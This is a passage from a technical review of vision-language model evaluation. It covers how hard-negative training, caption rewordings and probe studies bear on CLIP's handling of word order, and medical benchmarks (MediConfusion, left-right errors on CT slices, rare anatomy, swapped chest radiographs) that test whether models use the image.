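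Hsieh and colleagues then compared NegCLIP's accuracy on SugarCrepe with its accuracy on wrong captions made from the same COCO captions by the old method. The table shows the percentage accuracy when the wrong caption swaps two elements.

| | Wrong captions made the old way | SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 71.6 | 63.3 |
| CLIP with extra training only | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| NegCLIP | 94.4 | 75.3 |
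| Humans | 100 | 99.5 |

Hard negatives raised scores on the old captions by more than 25 points over extra training alone, but by only 4.5 points on SugarCrepe. Most of the apparent progress must therefore have come from learning to recognise the kind of wrong caption that a program produces. Similarly, a version of NegCLIP trained on captions with an inserted "not" scored 99.5% on wrong captions of that kind but did no better on old-style swaps than extra training alone.

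The original CLIP's failures still count after this correction, because clues in the wording make a test easier and it failed despite them. On SugarCrepe, which was built to avoid such clues, the 17 CLIP models scored between 50% and 75% when the wrong caption swapped words, while most of them scored over 90% when it named a different object. SugarCrepe may not settle the question either. Anudeep and Poddar cite later work in which simple rules that never use the image rival CLIP on most tests with one image and two captions.

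### Rejecting harmless rewordings

Hard negatives can also teach a model to distrust any change to a caption. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, tested this with *hard positives*, which are reworded captions that still fit the image. For a photograph of dry grass, they compared the following similarities:

| Caption | CLIP | CLIP trained with hard negatives | CLIP trained with hard negatives and hard positives |
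|---|---|---|---|
| "brown grass" (original) | 0.236 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| "blue grass" (wrong) | 0.240 | 0.143 | 0.231 |
| "chestnut grass" (also right) | 0.249 | 0.134 | 0.241 |

CLIP scores a caption with "blue grass" slightly above one with "brown grass." Training with hard negatives (captions altered to be wrong) corrects this, but the model then scores "chestnut grass" lowest of all, even though chestnut is a shade of brown. It apparently learned to reject altered captions regardless of whether the change affects their meaning.

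The full test has 56,191 images, each with an original caption, a hard negative and a hard positive. About half of the hard positives replace a word, as when "cutting board next to pan" becomes "cutting board near pan". The others change the order without changing the meaning, as when "the crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open door and the crouched cat". A model passes a case only if both correct captions score higher than the wrong one.

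Humans scored 99%. CLIP scored 12.9% lower than on the usual test, and models trained with hard negatives scored up to 38.7% lower. Part of any drop is due to the stricter rule, because a model that produced random scores would pass the usual test half the time and this one a third of the time, a loss of 17 points. CLIP's drop is therefore unremarkable, but the 38.7% drop is well beyond what the stricter rule would cause.

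Kamath and colleagues reduced the problem by adding 591,753 hard positives to the training data. However, models given only reordered positives improved on reordered captions but not on captions with replaced words, and vice versa. Like the NegCLIP results, this favours the view that models learn the specific changes they see in training rather than a general rule about meaning.

Other kinds of training may also make word order matter. Li, Huang and Tian hid the words for relations and attributes in COCO captions and trained CLIP to fill them in from the image. They also hid the corresponding parts of the image and trained CLIP to restore them from the caption. Without using any reworded captions, this training raised CLIP's relation score on ARO to 73.1% and its order score to 76.0%, compared with 64.3% and 49.1% after ordinary extra training.

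Wording in ARO that gives away the answer could inflate these figures too. But the method also scored six points higher than ordinary extra training on SugarCrepe cases where the wrong caption replaces a relation. This suggests that ordinary captions contain much of the necessary information, but the usual loss does little to make a model learn it. On What's Up, which tests where objects are relative to each other, the model scored only 43.2%, compared with 41.7% for chance.

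### Binding information that the comparison misses

The training explanation leaves open what goes wrong inside CLIP. Its image and text vectors may lack information about which attribute belongs to which object, or both may contain it in forms that do not match when CLIP compares them. In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) examined images and texts separately to find out which is true.

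The researchers used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that multiply each number in a vector by a learned weight and add up the results. If a probe can predict a property from a vector, the vector contains information about it in an easily readable form. The researchers left CLIP unchanged and used computer-generated scenes with two objects, such as a red cube and a blue cylinder. For each type of object, they trained one probe to predict its colour from the image vector and another to predict it from the text vector. They then tested the probes on scenes with combinations of colour and object that were absent from the training data.

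On CLEVR, a set of images of simple coloured shapes, the image probes were right 96% of the time and the text probes 100%. When CLIP had to choose between the right caption and one with the colours swapped, it was right only 56% of the time. So the image and text vectors each contained the information about which colour went with which shape, but CLIP's comparison of the vectors barely used it.

Koishigarina and colleagues compare the 96% with a chance level of 12%, because there are eight possible colours, but this makes the result look stronger than it is. A vector that recorded "red, blue, cube, cylinder" without linking colours to shapes would narrow the choice to two colours, and guessing between them would give 50%. The researchers also trained encoders to register the attributes but not which object they belonged to, which provides a better baseline. Probes reached 66% on those encoders'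 image vectors and 85% on their text vectors, still clearly below CLIP's 96% and 100%.

A second experiment avoids this weakness. The images showed green spheres and red cubes, and half of the images also contained a single red sphere. A list of the colours and shapes present would be the same with or without it. A probe on CLIP's image vectors detected the red sphere with over 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects, while CLIP's own matching of images to captions stayed at chance. But as the number of objects grew, accuracy in naming an object's colour fell from about 90% to about 60% for images, while it stayed above 80% for text.

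A small invented example shows how two vectors can both contain a binding and still not match. Suppose the image encoder records it in the third number and the text encoder in the fourth. For an image of a red cube and a blue sphere, the vectors might be:

| | Vector | Similarity before | Caption vector with the last two numbers exchanged | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | (1, 1, 1, 0) | | | |
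| "red cube and blue sphere" | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0.67 | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| "blue cube and red sphere" | (1, 1, 0, −1) | 0.67 | (1, 1, −1, 0) | 0.33 |

The third number of the image vector, which encodes the binding, is multiplied by a 0 in both caption vectors, so it doesn't affect the scores and the two captions score the same. Swapping the last two numbers in every caption vector fixes this without changing either encoder.

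Koishigarina and colleagues applied the same idea to CLIP by learning a matrix *A* that transforms every text vector. The score for an image vector *v* and a text vector *t* becomes

$$\text{score}(v,t)=v\cdot(A\,t)$$

The matrix starts as the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Training then adjusts it with the contrastive loss, using swapped captions in the batch as for NegCLIP, while both encoders stay fixed. For the version of CLIP used on photographs, this means training about 262,000 numbers instead of 151 million. On CLEVR, accuracy in choosing the right caption rose from 58% without the matrix to 95% with it.

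The cosine similarity between the weights of the image and text probes rose from 0.20 to 0.75 after the transformation. This is good evidence that, for colours and shapes in simple scenes, the failure lies mainly in the alignment between the image and text sides.

The evidence is weaker for photographs. The matrix raised accuracy on ARO's relations from 63% to 82%, about as much as NegCLIP did, but those captions contain the clues that Hsieh and colleagues found, and the matrix also learned from artificially swapped captions. It raised accuracy on SugarCrepe's swaps from 62% to 74%, but Hsieh and colleagues had reached 70.8% with ordinary extra training on COCO, so little of that gain may come from the binding itself. A matrix trained on a different collection of captions reached 68%. The probes also tested only attributes, such as whether the cube is red, and a vector that makes attributes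 easy to read off may not do the same for relations, such as whether the horse is doing the eating.

Other findings are also evidence against a single cause. Anudeep and Poddar tried a learned scoring rule of the same general form on tests with two images and two captions, and it raised scores by less than one point. They also applied Winoground's text score to ColorSwap, a set of 300 items in which two colours swap places. CLIP scored 35.7%, where chance is 25%, and the newer encoder SigLIP-SO400M scored 67.3%. Contrastive encoders therefore differ a good deal in how well their image and text sides agree on which attribute belongs to which object.

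*Language-Image Alignment with Fixed Text Encoders* (2025) cites research that improved the handling of such captions by replacing CLIP's text encoder with a language model and training it together with the image encoder. This suggests that the text encoder is at fault, but it doesn't contradict the probe results, because a text vector can capture "red cube and blue sphere" and still lose the structure of a more complicated sentence. There is still good evidence that the usual training allows both faults, because correcting either would hardly lower the loss.

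### COMPASS and captions with many parts

Long captions cause difficulties that have little to do with word order. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) studied these difficulties in *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*. Their test, COMPASS, uses 5,000 images from Visual Genome, with captions that GPT-4o mini wrote from the labels. Researchers had commonly assumed that models fail on long captions because they cannot combine the parts, so COMPASS measures how much worse models do when the parts appear together than when they appear separately.

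One caption reads "There is a dark brown sofa in the living room. There is a ceiling." It has five parts: three objects (sofa, living room, ceiling), one attribute (dark brown) and one relation (in). In the composed task, the model has to rank this caption above five wrong ones, each with one part replaced, such as "chair" for "sofa". In the decomposed task, the model receives five short captions, one for each part, and has to choose each over a wrong version with the same replacement. For example, it has to choose "There is a sofa in the image" over "There is a chair in the image". The model passes only if it gets all five right.

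The *compositional integration gap* is the pass rate on the decomposed task minus the pass rate on the composed one:

$$\Delta = R_{\text{decomposed}} - R_{\text{composed}}$$

A positive gap means the model did better with the separate parts. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, over captions of different lengths.

| | Objects and attributes | Objects and relations | All three |
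|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 2.4 | 17.6 | 0.8 |
| SigLIP 2 | 12.7 | 8.6 | 2.6 |
| PE-CLIP | 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| BLIP-L | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 11.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| NegCLIP | −2.7 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| CE-CLIP | −20.3 | −5.0 | −5.7 |

Most gaps are positive, so models usually do worse when they have to combine parts. The exceptions were NegCLIP on one type of caption and CE-CLIP on all three, which did better with the whole caption. Both were trained with hard negatives, and Gandhi and colleagues take this as a sign that such training helps a model use the parts together. These models may also have done better because they had learned to spot a replaced word in a longer caption, and the very short captions were unlike their training data.

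For most models, the gap between the composed and decomposed tasks is small compared with the total drop in pass rate. As cases grew from two parts, an object and its attribute, to twelve, OpenCLIP's pass rate fell from 55.7% to 7.5% on the composed task and from 55.3% to 9.6% on the decomposed task, where it judged the parts one at a time. Separating the parts therefore prevented hardly any of the decline. Even with only two parts, OpenCLIP failed almost half the decomposed cases, so part of the problem is recognizing the individual parts.

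However, the gap probably understates how much combining parts hurts performance, because the two tasks have different chance levels. With twelve parts, random scoring would rank the correct composed caption first in one of 13 cases, or 7.7% of the time, but would get all twelve separate comparisons right in only about 0.02% of cases. OpenCLIP's 7.5% on the composed task is therefore no better than chance, while its 9.6% on the decomposed task is far above it. Part of the decline on the decomposed task also occurs because the model must judge every part correctly. A model that judged each part correctly 82% of the time, independently of the others, would get two right in 67% of cases and twelve right in 9%.

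Gandhi and colleagues' second experiment avoids this difficulty by always using four wrong captions, however long the right one is. All four change the same kind of part, such as attributes. Each additional attribute in a caption lowered accuracy on attributes by 2.4 to 4.1 points, depending on the model and the type of caption. Additional objects mostly lowered accuracy on objects, and additional relations mostly lowered accuracy on relations. Adding parts of a different kind usually did no harm and often helped. If caption length alone were the cause, every kind of addition should lower accuracy. NegCLIP and CE-CLIP showed the same pattern as the other models, so training with hard negatives had not removed this weakness.

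COMPASS does not measure whether a model can tell who is eating whom, because its wrong captions replace a part with something absent from the image's labels and never exchange two parts. A model that ignored word order but recognised every object, attribute and relation could pass every case. The results therefore favour an additional explanation, that encoders become less reliable when they must register several things of the same kind. Gandhi and colleagues leave open whether the vectors omit some of these things or the comparison between image and text fails to use what the vectors contain.

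## Medical images that models confuse, and errors of left and right

Two medical scans can differ in one small detail that decides the treatment, such as whether an artery is narrowed or completely blocked. Contrastive training rarely forces an encoder to record such details, just as it rarely forces one to record word order. In *MediConfusion*, Sepehri, Fabian and colleagues (2024) searched for medical images that an encoder had confused and tested whether generative VLMs could tell them apart.

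### How MediConfusion finds confusable pairs

Sepehri and colleagues applied the method of *Eyes Wide Shut?* to ROCO, a collection of about 80,000 captioned radiology images from medical articles. They proceeded in four steps:

1. A program draws pairs of images at random and computes two cosine similarities for each pair. One uses BiomedCLIP, a contrastive encoder trained on biomedical images and captions, and the other uses DINOv2, which learned from images alone.
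2. The program keeps a pair if the similarity is at least 0.9 for BiomedCLIP and at most 0.75 for DINOv2. The first condition finds images that BiomedCLIP barely distinguishes, and the second excludes images that really do look alike, such as two copies of the same scan.
3. GPT-4 receives the two captions without the images and writes one question with two possible answers, one right for the first image and the other right for the second. Images with captions of under 100 characters drop out beforehand, because such captions contain too little detail.
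4. A radiologist corrects the wording and rates the question for each image from 1 to 10. Any factual error means a rating of 1, and a pair stays in the test only if both ratings are at least 5.

This left 176 pairs, and therefore 352 questions, from nine areas of medicine.

The captions and the radiologist's review establish that two images differ clinically; the similarity scores do not. DINOv2 may give two scans a low similarity score because they were cropped differently, while the question asks about a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that BiomedCLIP lost the detail the question asks about, and the tested model may use a different encoder.

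### Scores on MediConfusion

*Set accuracy* is the share of pairs for which the model answers correctly for both images. *Individual accuracy* is the share of all answers that are correct, and the *confusion score* is the share of pairs for which the model gives the same answer twice. A model that ignored the images would have a confusion score of 100%, an individual accuracy of 50% and a set accuracy of 0%.

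Sepehri and colleagues tested 13 models. The table shows the five commercial ones, in per cent.

| | Set accuracy | Individual accuracy | Confusion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.55 | 61.93 | 67.05 |
| o1 | 21.59 | 57.95 | 72.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.89 | 51.14 | 58.52 |
| GPT-4o | 18.75 | 56.25 | 75.00 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8.52 | 50.85 | 84.09 |
| Random guessing | 25.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 |

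The three medical models did worse, with a set accuracy of 1.14% for LLaVA-Med, 4.55% for Med-Flamingo and 5.68% for RadFM, even though their training data included these images and captions. RadFM does not use a CLIP-type encoder, so the problem is not confined to such encoders.

Sepehri and colleagues state in their abstract that every model performed below random guessing, but Gemini 2.0 Flash performed above it. It solved 52 pairs, while guessing would solve 44 on average and 52 or more roughly one time in ten. Its accuracy on individual questions is stronger evidence that it used the images, because guessing would almost never get 61.93% of 352 questions right.

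A model can detect differences between the images even if its set accuracy is below chance. GPT-4o gave the same answer for both images in 132 of the 176 pairs, so it failed those pairs. In the other 44, it was right about both images in 33 and wrong about both in 11, which means it was right three times out of four when it gave different answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave different answers more often, but was right only about half the time when it did.

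Sepehri and colleagues say the images are "clearly distinct for medical experts", but they base this on one radiologist's review and report no scores for human readers. The test also contains only pairs chosen to be difficult, so GPT-4o's set accuracy of 19% does not show how often it would be wrong about ordinary scans.

To describe what the models confuse, the researchers had GPT-4 summarise the differences between the paired captions, and the radiologist corrected the result. They list four types:

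- **Normal anatomy and disease**, for example a normal joint at the top of the neck and a dislocated one.
- **Brightness of a lesion**, which on some MRI scans helps to tell a solid growth from one filled with fluid.
- **Blood vessels**, such as a partly narrowed artery and a completely blocked one.
- **Medical devices**, such as the presence of a stent or a guidewire.

There are no separate scores for the four types, so the list describes what the questions are about, not which mistakes are most common. One scan had the answer printed on it next to an arrow. The commercial models and two of the open models answered this question correctly every time, probably because they could read the text. None of the medical models answered it correctly every time.

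### Later results on the same pairs

These scores are out of date, since the newest models in the table are from the o1 and Gemini 2.0 generation. *DoubleTake* (Patel and Patel, 2026) reports a set accuracy of 43.75% for Gemini 2.0 Pro, but it changed the procedure, and the model is from the same generation.

Their method retrieves three reference images for each scan: a very similar one, a less similar one that differs from the first, and an even less similar but still plausible one. The model compares the scan with each reference, votes for an answer and states its confidence. A program then adds up the votes, weighted by confidence. If both scans in a pair get the same answer, or if the result for either is unclear, the model receives the two scans together and can revise its answers.

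Almost all the gain comes from this last step. Without it, set accuracy fell to 27.84%, slightly below the 29.55% that Patel and Patel report for asking the model directly. Like group matching, this step depends on a second image whose correct answer is the other one, and Patel and Patel acknowledge that such pairs may not be available elsewhere.

The 29.55% is also uncertain. Patel and Patel attribute this result, the individual accuracy and the confusion score to Gemini 2.0 Pro, but all three figures are identical to those Sepehri and colleagues reported for Gemini 2.0 Flash. If Patel and Patel took the figures from the earlier paper, they compared two different models. Neither paper shows how a frontier model of late 2026 would perform.

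### Left and right on CT slices

Deciding which of two organs is further to the left looks much easier than spotting a blocked artery. *Your other Left!* (Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can judge the relative positions of structures in 4,878 slices from abdominal CT scans. A segmentation program outlined the organs, bones and vessels in each slice. The researchers chose two structures at least 50 pixels apart and asked a yes-or-no question such as "Is the left kidney below the stomach?" They determined the correct answer from the centres of the two outlines, and half of the questions had the answer "yes".

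A model could answer many such questions from knowledge of anatomy without looking at the image, because the liver is nearly always on the same side of the stomach. *Do Medical Vision Models Reason About Anatomy?* (2026), which introduces another test of medical images, concedes that questions about relative position are not strictly free of this problem. To address it, Wolf and colleagues rotated and flipped the slices at random, so that textbook anatomy no longer predicted where an organ would appear, and told the models to answer from the image and not from anatomy.

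On plain slices, GPT-4o and three open models (Pixtral, Llama 3.2 and Janus Pro) were each right about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

The researchers then marked the two structures with numbers, letters or coloured dots and included the markers in the questions, as in "Is the left kidney (A) below the stomach (B)?" This helped little, and the best result was about 60% accuracy, for GPT-4o with letters. But when the researchers left out the organs' names and asked only whether the letter A was below the letter B, GPT-4o was right more than 85% of the time. Pixtral's accuracy with coloured dots rose from about 55% to over 75% when the names were left out.

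GPT-4o and Pixtral could often read the positions of the markers, but they did worse on the same images and markers when the question named the organs. Janus Pro and Llama 3.2 also had trouble with markers on a plain white background, so their weakness is not specific to medicine.

To find out what the names did, Wolf and colleagues scored the answers to the left-right questions on plain slices in two ways. One counted an answer as correct if it fitted the positions on the screen, and the other if it fitted normal anatomy. The results in per cent were:

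| | Correct by the image | Correct by normal anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 75.7 |
| Pixtral | 50.8 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.2 | 49.1 | 54.7 |
| Janus Pro | 49.0 | 49.3 |

GPT-4o's answers were unrelated to the positions on the screen but matched textbook anatomy three times out of four. This is good evidence that it answered largely from what it had learned about anatomy. The evidence is weaker for Pixtral, and Wolf and colleagues do not make this claim about the other two models.

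The strongest objection is that the models may have understood the question differently. Radiologists name sides from the patient's point of view, and a CT slice in the standard display shows the patient's right on the left of the screen. For a radiologist, the liver is to the right of the stomach even though it appears further left. GPT-4o may have followed this convention, so some of its "wrong" answers may be correct medical usage. The instruction to answer from the image makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Either way, a model that gives the usual side without checking the scan does not help a doctor.

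The four models above were all general-purpose. In *Medical-Checklist*, Limanond, Suganuma and Okatani (2026) tested four medical models by having them choose between an original caption and a copy with one medical term replaced by a random term of the same category. When the replaced term was spatial, the models chose correctly 49.11% to 53.91% of the time, where chance is 50%.

This result is only partly about left and right, because the spatial category also includes words such as "linear" and "ovoid shape". The models are also several years old. LLaVA-Med gave a usable answer in only 48.4% of the tests, and further training on the answer format raised its accuracy on spatial terms to 69.63%. Some of this gain may come from recognising altered captions without using the image, since most of them make no medical sense.

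### A patient with mirrored organs

Textbook answers about where organs lie are wrong for patients with *situs inversus*, whose internal organs mirror the usual arrangement. These patients have the liver on the left and the stomach, spleen and heart on the right, as *A Case Report of Dextrocardia with Situs Inversus* describes. The condition occurs in about one in 10,000 births, according to *Flipping the Script*, a report on heart imaging in such a patient.

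A doctor might show a model a slice from a scan and ask whether the liver is to the patient's right of the stomach. The slice could come from a patient with normal anatomy or one with mirrored organs, or someone could have flipped the image by mistake.

| | Liver on the screen | Textbook answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal anatomy, standard display | Left of the stomach | Yes | Yes |
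| Mirrored organs, standard display | Right of the stomach | Yes | No |
| Normal anatomy, flipped by mistake | Right of the stomach | Yes | Yes |

The textbook answer is wrong only for the patient with mirrored organs. To answer correctly, the model has to find both organs, detect that they have changed places, and convert the side of the screen to the side of the patient. It also has to rule out a flipped slice, which would look almost the same, so it needs a side marker on the image or reliable information about how the scanner recorded the image.

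Always answering "yes" would be right for about 9,999 of 10,000 patients, so ordinary accuracy would not reveal whether a model ignored the scan. The same problem affects tests built from normal anatomy. Tripathi, Seker and colleagues (2026) warn in *SPARC-Rad* that a model can do well on broad radiology tests and still reverse left and right. Their 300 questions test sides and positions directly, but the images come from healthy people, so a model could still answer some of the questions from textbook knowledge of how organs lie.

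Real patients with unusual anatomy provide a better test. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) matched 100 images of rare anatomy with 100 images of normal anatomy. In its example of situs inversus, most models placed the tip of the heart on the patient's left, although it was on the right. Other images show, for example, a sixth finger or two kidneys fused into one. The table gives the accuracy of some of the 25 models and of three medical students, and the share of rare cases answered as if the anatomy were normal, all in per cent.

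| | Accuracy, normal anatomy | Accuracy, rare anatomy | Normal answer for rare anatomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91.2 | 83.0 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5 | 79.9 | 43.9 | 49.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| MedGemma 4B | 69.9 | 33.0 | 44.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.1 | 26.0 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.9 | 25.0 | 71.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best model on normal anatomy and one of the worst on rare anatomy, so a high score on ordinary patients can be misleading. The students' results show that the rare features were usually visible. Many of the answers are numbers, which avoids the ambiguity of left and right. For example, when a patient had one fused kidney, the models answered "two" in 96% of cases.

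When Mayer and colleagues mentioned the possibility of rare anatomy in the question, accuracy on the rare images rose by 4 to 14 points for all but one of the models they tried this with, but the gap remained. The largest Qwen3-VL model was hardly more accurate on rare anatomy than the smallest (25.9% against 25.0%). When the models could also answer "Unsure", leading ones did so for only 2.5% of the rare images on average. The test had only 100 rare images, too few to show much about any single condition, including situs inversus.

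A different design may help a model to recognise organs in unusual places. *AnatomiX, an Anatomy-Aware Grounded Multimodal Large Language Model for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Hashmi, Saeed and Lippert, 2026) describes a model that first locates 36 structures in a chest radiograph and then passes them to a language model. In an example from the paper, it still finds the correct structures after the image is flipped, while RadVLM, an earlier model, picks the wrong ones. An example does not show how often the model succeeds, and a flipped image is ambiguous because it could also come from a patient with mirrored organs. A model that recognises the right lung by its shape will name it correctly on a flipped radiograph, but in a patient with mirrored organs the lung with that shape is on the left, so the model would name the wrong side.

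People make this error too. *Dextrocardia With Situs Inversus in a COVID-19 Patient* reports that doctors often mistake a chest radiograph of a patient with situs inversus for a normal one displayed backwards, and that the heart's unusual position can delay diagnosis in an emergency. A model that gave the textbook answer would confirm the doctor's error when a second reader would be most useful.

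Confusing left and right can also make a patient appear to have a disease that they do not have. *Myocardial Perfusion Spect Imaging in Dextrocardia* describes how this can happen in a scan that measures blood supply to the heart muscle. In a mirrored heart, the outer side wall and the wall between the two halves change places. If nobody notices and the usual analysis runs, a healthy heart can appear to have a gap in the blood supply to its side wall, and the report may describe a defect. Wolf and colleagues cite more drastic harm from radiologists' location errors, including procedures on the wrong side of the body and operations at the wrong level of the spine. These examples involve people and conventional software, so they do not show how often a VLM would cause such harm.

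### How far the likeness to role swaps goes

Swapping the two organs in "the liver is to the right of the stomach" is a role swap, and there is direct evidence from ordinary images that role errors and position errors occur together.

In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) asked models whether one object was to the left or right of another, or above or below it. They then swapped either the objects in the picture or their names in the question, which should reverse the answer. On photographs of household objects, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral answered 88.85% of the original questions correctly. It was right both before and after the change in 78.31% of cases when the objects were swapped and in 81.03% when the names were. On simple drawn scenes, however, five of the ten VLMs made no mistakes of either kind.

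Song and colleagues also copied internal values from one run of a model into another to see which ones changed the answer. Locating the objects and identifying which one the question asks about depended partly on different values. Mistakes in these two tasks therefore look alike in the model's answers but can have different causes. None of these images were medical.

The best evidence for the similarity on CT slices is that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from over 85% to about 60% when the question named the marked organs. Letters showed the model where the organs were, but it still got their relation wrong. For slices without markers, the similarity is only a plausible guess, because the model may instead have failed to find the stomach.

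The comparison with MediConfusion is only an analogy. Its images differ in details such as whether a stent is present or whether a growth is solid or filled with fluid, and no two things in them swap roles. But in both cases, a model often gives the same answer for two images that need different answers, as CLIP did with the left-right photographs.

BLIP went against prior knowledge when it preferred the caption in which the grass eats the horse, while GPT-4o tended to follow prior knowledge even when the slice showed something else. Training a model to favour plausible statements would correct the first kind of error but make the second worse.

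## Chest radiographs exchanged for another patient's

A model that answers from prior knowledge can also score well on chest radiographs, because it can guess how likely a disease is from its name. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by keeping the question the same and exchanging the radiograph for another patient's. A model that correctly reports a collapsed lung should report it again for another patient who has one, and change its answer for a patient who doesn't.

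### The questions and the systems

Most of the 2,548 questions ask whether a finding is present, for example "Is pneumonia present in this chest X-ray?", and the model has to answer with a single word, yes or no. The rest quote a sentence from a report and ask whether it describes the radiograph. All the radiographs belong to MIMIC-CXR, a large collection from one American hospital, but the questions come from three sources:

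| Source | Question | Correct answer "Yes" | Correct answer "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-CXR | Is the finding present? | 452 | 0 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Is the finding present? | 650 | 750 |
| ReXErr | Does the sentence describe the radiograph? | 120 | 576 |

Eight systems with openly available weights answered the questions. Five are VLMs, of which Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and Mistral-Small-4-119B are general-purpose, while MedGemma-1.5-4B and LLaVA-Med-7B are medical. Two language models, MedGemma-27B-text and DeepSeek-R1-7B, served as text-only controls. The eighth receives only the image and combines RAD-DINO, an image encoder trained on radiographs, with a simple classifier for each finding.

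### Two swaps and the measure built from them

Each system answered every question about a finding with the original radiograph and with two replacements. In the *same-label swap*, the new radiograph comes from another patient for whom the correct answer is the same. In the *opposite-label swap*, it comes from a patient for whom the correct answer is the opposite. Lotfinia and colleagues then took the questions that a system had answered correctly with the original radiograph and calculated two rates:

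- The *unrelated-image answer rate* (UAR) is the percentage of these answers that stay the same after the same-label swap.
- The *opposite-label flip rate* (OFR) is the percentage of these answers that change after the opposite-label swap.

A system that read every radiograph correctly would score 100% on both. A system that tossed a coin for every new radiograph would score 50% on both, so a flip rate of 50% means little by itself. The *swap specificity premium* (SSP) corrects for this by subtracting the answers that changed when they should have stayed the same:

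$$\text{SSP}=\text{OFR}-(100-\text{UAR})$$

For the coin, this gives 50 − (100 − 50) = 0. LLaVA-Med-7B kept all its correct answers after both swaps, so its SSP is 0 − (100 − 100) = 0. MedGemma-1.5-4B kept 76.1% of its correct answers after the same-label swap and flipped 53.5% after the opposite-label swap, so its SSP is 53.5 − (100 − 76.1) = 29.6.

The average of the two rates is the system's accuracy on the replacement radiographs, because an answer is correct for the replacement if it stays the same after the same-label swap or flips after the opposite-label swap. For MedGemma-1.5-4B, this accuracy is 64.8%, compared with 50% by chance.

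| | UAR | OFR | SSP | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO with classifiers | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 | 72.2 (findings only) |
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 | 68.8 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 | 65.0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 | 46.6 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100 | 0 | 0 | 47.9 |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 55.3 |
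| DeepSeek-R1-7B (no image) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 40.7 |

The first four systems use the image, but they flipped only 48.4% to 59.5% of their correct answers when the label changed. In the remaining cases, they repeated an answer that was now wrong. They may have ignored the new radiograph or misread it, since either would lead them to repeat the old answer.

The flip rate depended heavily on the finding. For pneumonia and for consolidation (fluid or other material filling the lung's air spaces), the four systems flipped between 66.7% and 91.6% of their correct answers. For atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung), three of them flipped only 2.3% to 5.7%, which means they almost always gave the same answer whatever the radiograph showed.

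Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the exchange changed the label and 13.6% when it did not, so its changes barely depended on the finding. It answered "No" to more than nine in ten questions about findings. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "Yes" to every question. The set-up may be partly responsible, since Lotfinia and colleagues ran a converted version of the model without comparing it with the original. When they dropped the instruction to answer with a single word, LLaVA-Med mostly returned nothing. They also ran a compressed version of Mistral.

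A positive SSP shows that answers depend on something in the radiograph that goes with the label, which may not be the finding itself. The replacement radiographs match on only one label, so they can differ in other diseases, tubes and the view (the direction of the X-ray beam). Hospitals often use portable machines for seriously ill patients, which send the beam from front to back, so a model could learn to answer "Yes" more often for such images. On the 680 questions where all three radiographs had the same view, the SSP of the four systems that used the images was 16.1 to 33.5, compared with 22.7 to 41.8 on the full set. The smaller set also has a different mix of questions, so the view may not explain the whole drop.

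The labels come from a program that reads the radiology reports. It can misread a report or repeat a radiologist's mistake, so even a perfect reader of the radiographs would score below an SSP of 100. Lotfinia and colleagues repeated the swaps on 1,380 questions from CheXpert, a Stanford collection, and every system showed the same kind of behaviour. However, a similar program produced the CheXpert labels.

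### How a model without the radiograph scored 91.8%

MedGemma-27B-text answered 55.3% of the questions correctly without receiving any radiographs, more than LLaVA-Med-7B and Mistral-Small-4-119B did with them. On the questions from MS-CXR, it scored 91.8%, higher than Gemma-4-26B, the most accurate of the five VLMs overall.

The mix of questions explains this. MS-CXR records where findings are visible on a radiograph, so it contains only findings that are present, and a program that always printed "Yes" would score 100%. MedGemma-27B-text answered "Yes" to 92.6% of all questions about findings. It therefore got about 415 of the 452 MS-CXR questions right, but only 650 (46.4%) of the 1,400 MIMIC-CXR questions, where "No" is correct slightly more often than "Yes". Its accuracy on the two groups together was 57.5%.

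MedGemma-27B-text's lead over the two VLMs is also less impressive because both scored below the 52.0% that always answering "No" would get on the full set. Its overall score of 55.3% leaves out 251 questions about report sentences that it declined to answer. If they count as wrong, its score drops to 49.8%.

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of *sensitivity* (the share of questions with the correct answer "Yes" that a system answers correctly) and *specificity* (the same share for "No" questions). A program that always gives the same answer scores 100% on one and 0% on the other, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, however common that answer is. On the 1,976 questions that cannot be answered without the radiograph, Gemma-4-26B reached 63.4%, Qwen3-VL-32B 61.0% and MedGemma-1.5-4B 57.4%, compared with 53.0% for MedGemma-27B-text.

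Gemma led by 10.4 points on the questions that both systems answered, so the radiograph helped, but by much less than a reader might expect from an accuracy of 68.8%. On the questions about report sentences, Gemma and Qwen were less than one point ahead in balanced accuracy, which could easily be chance.

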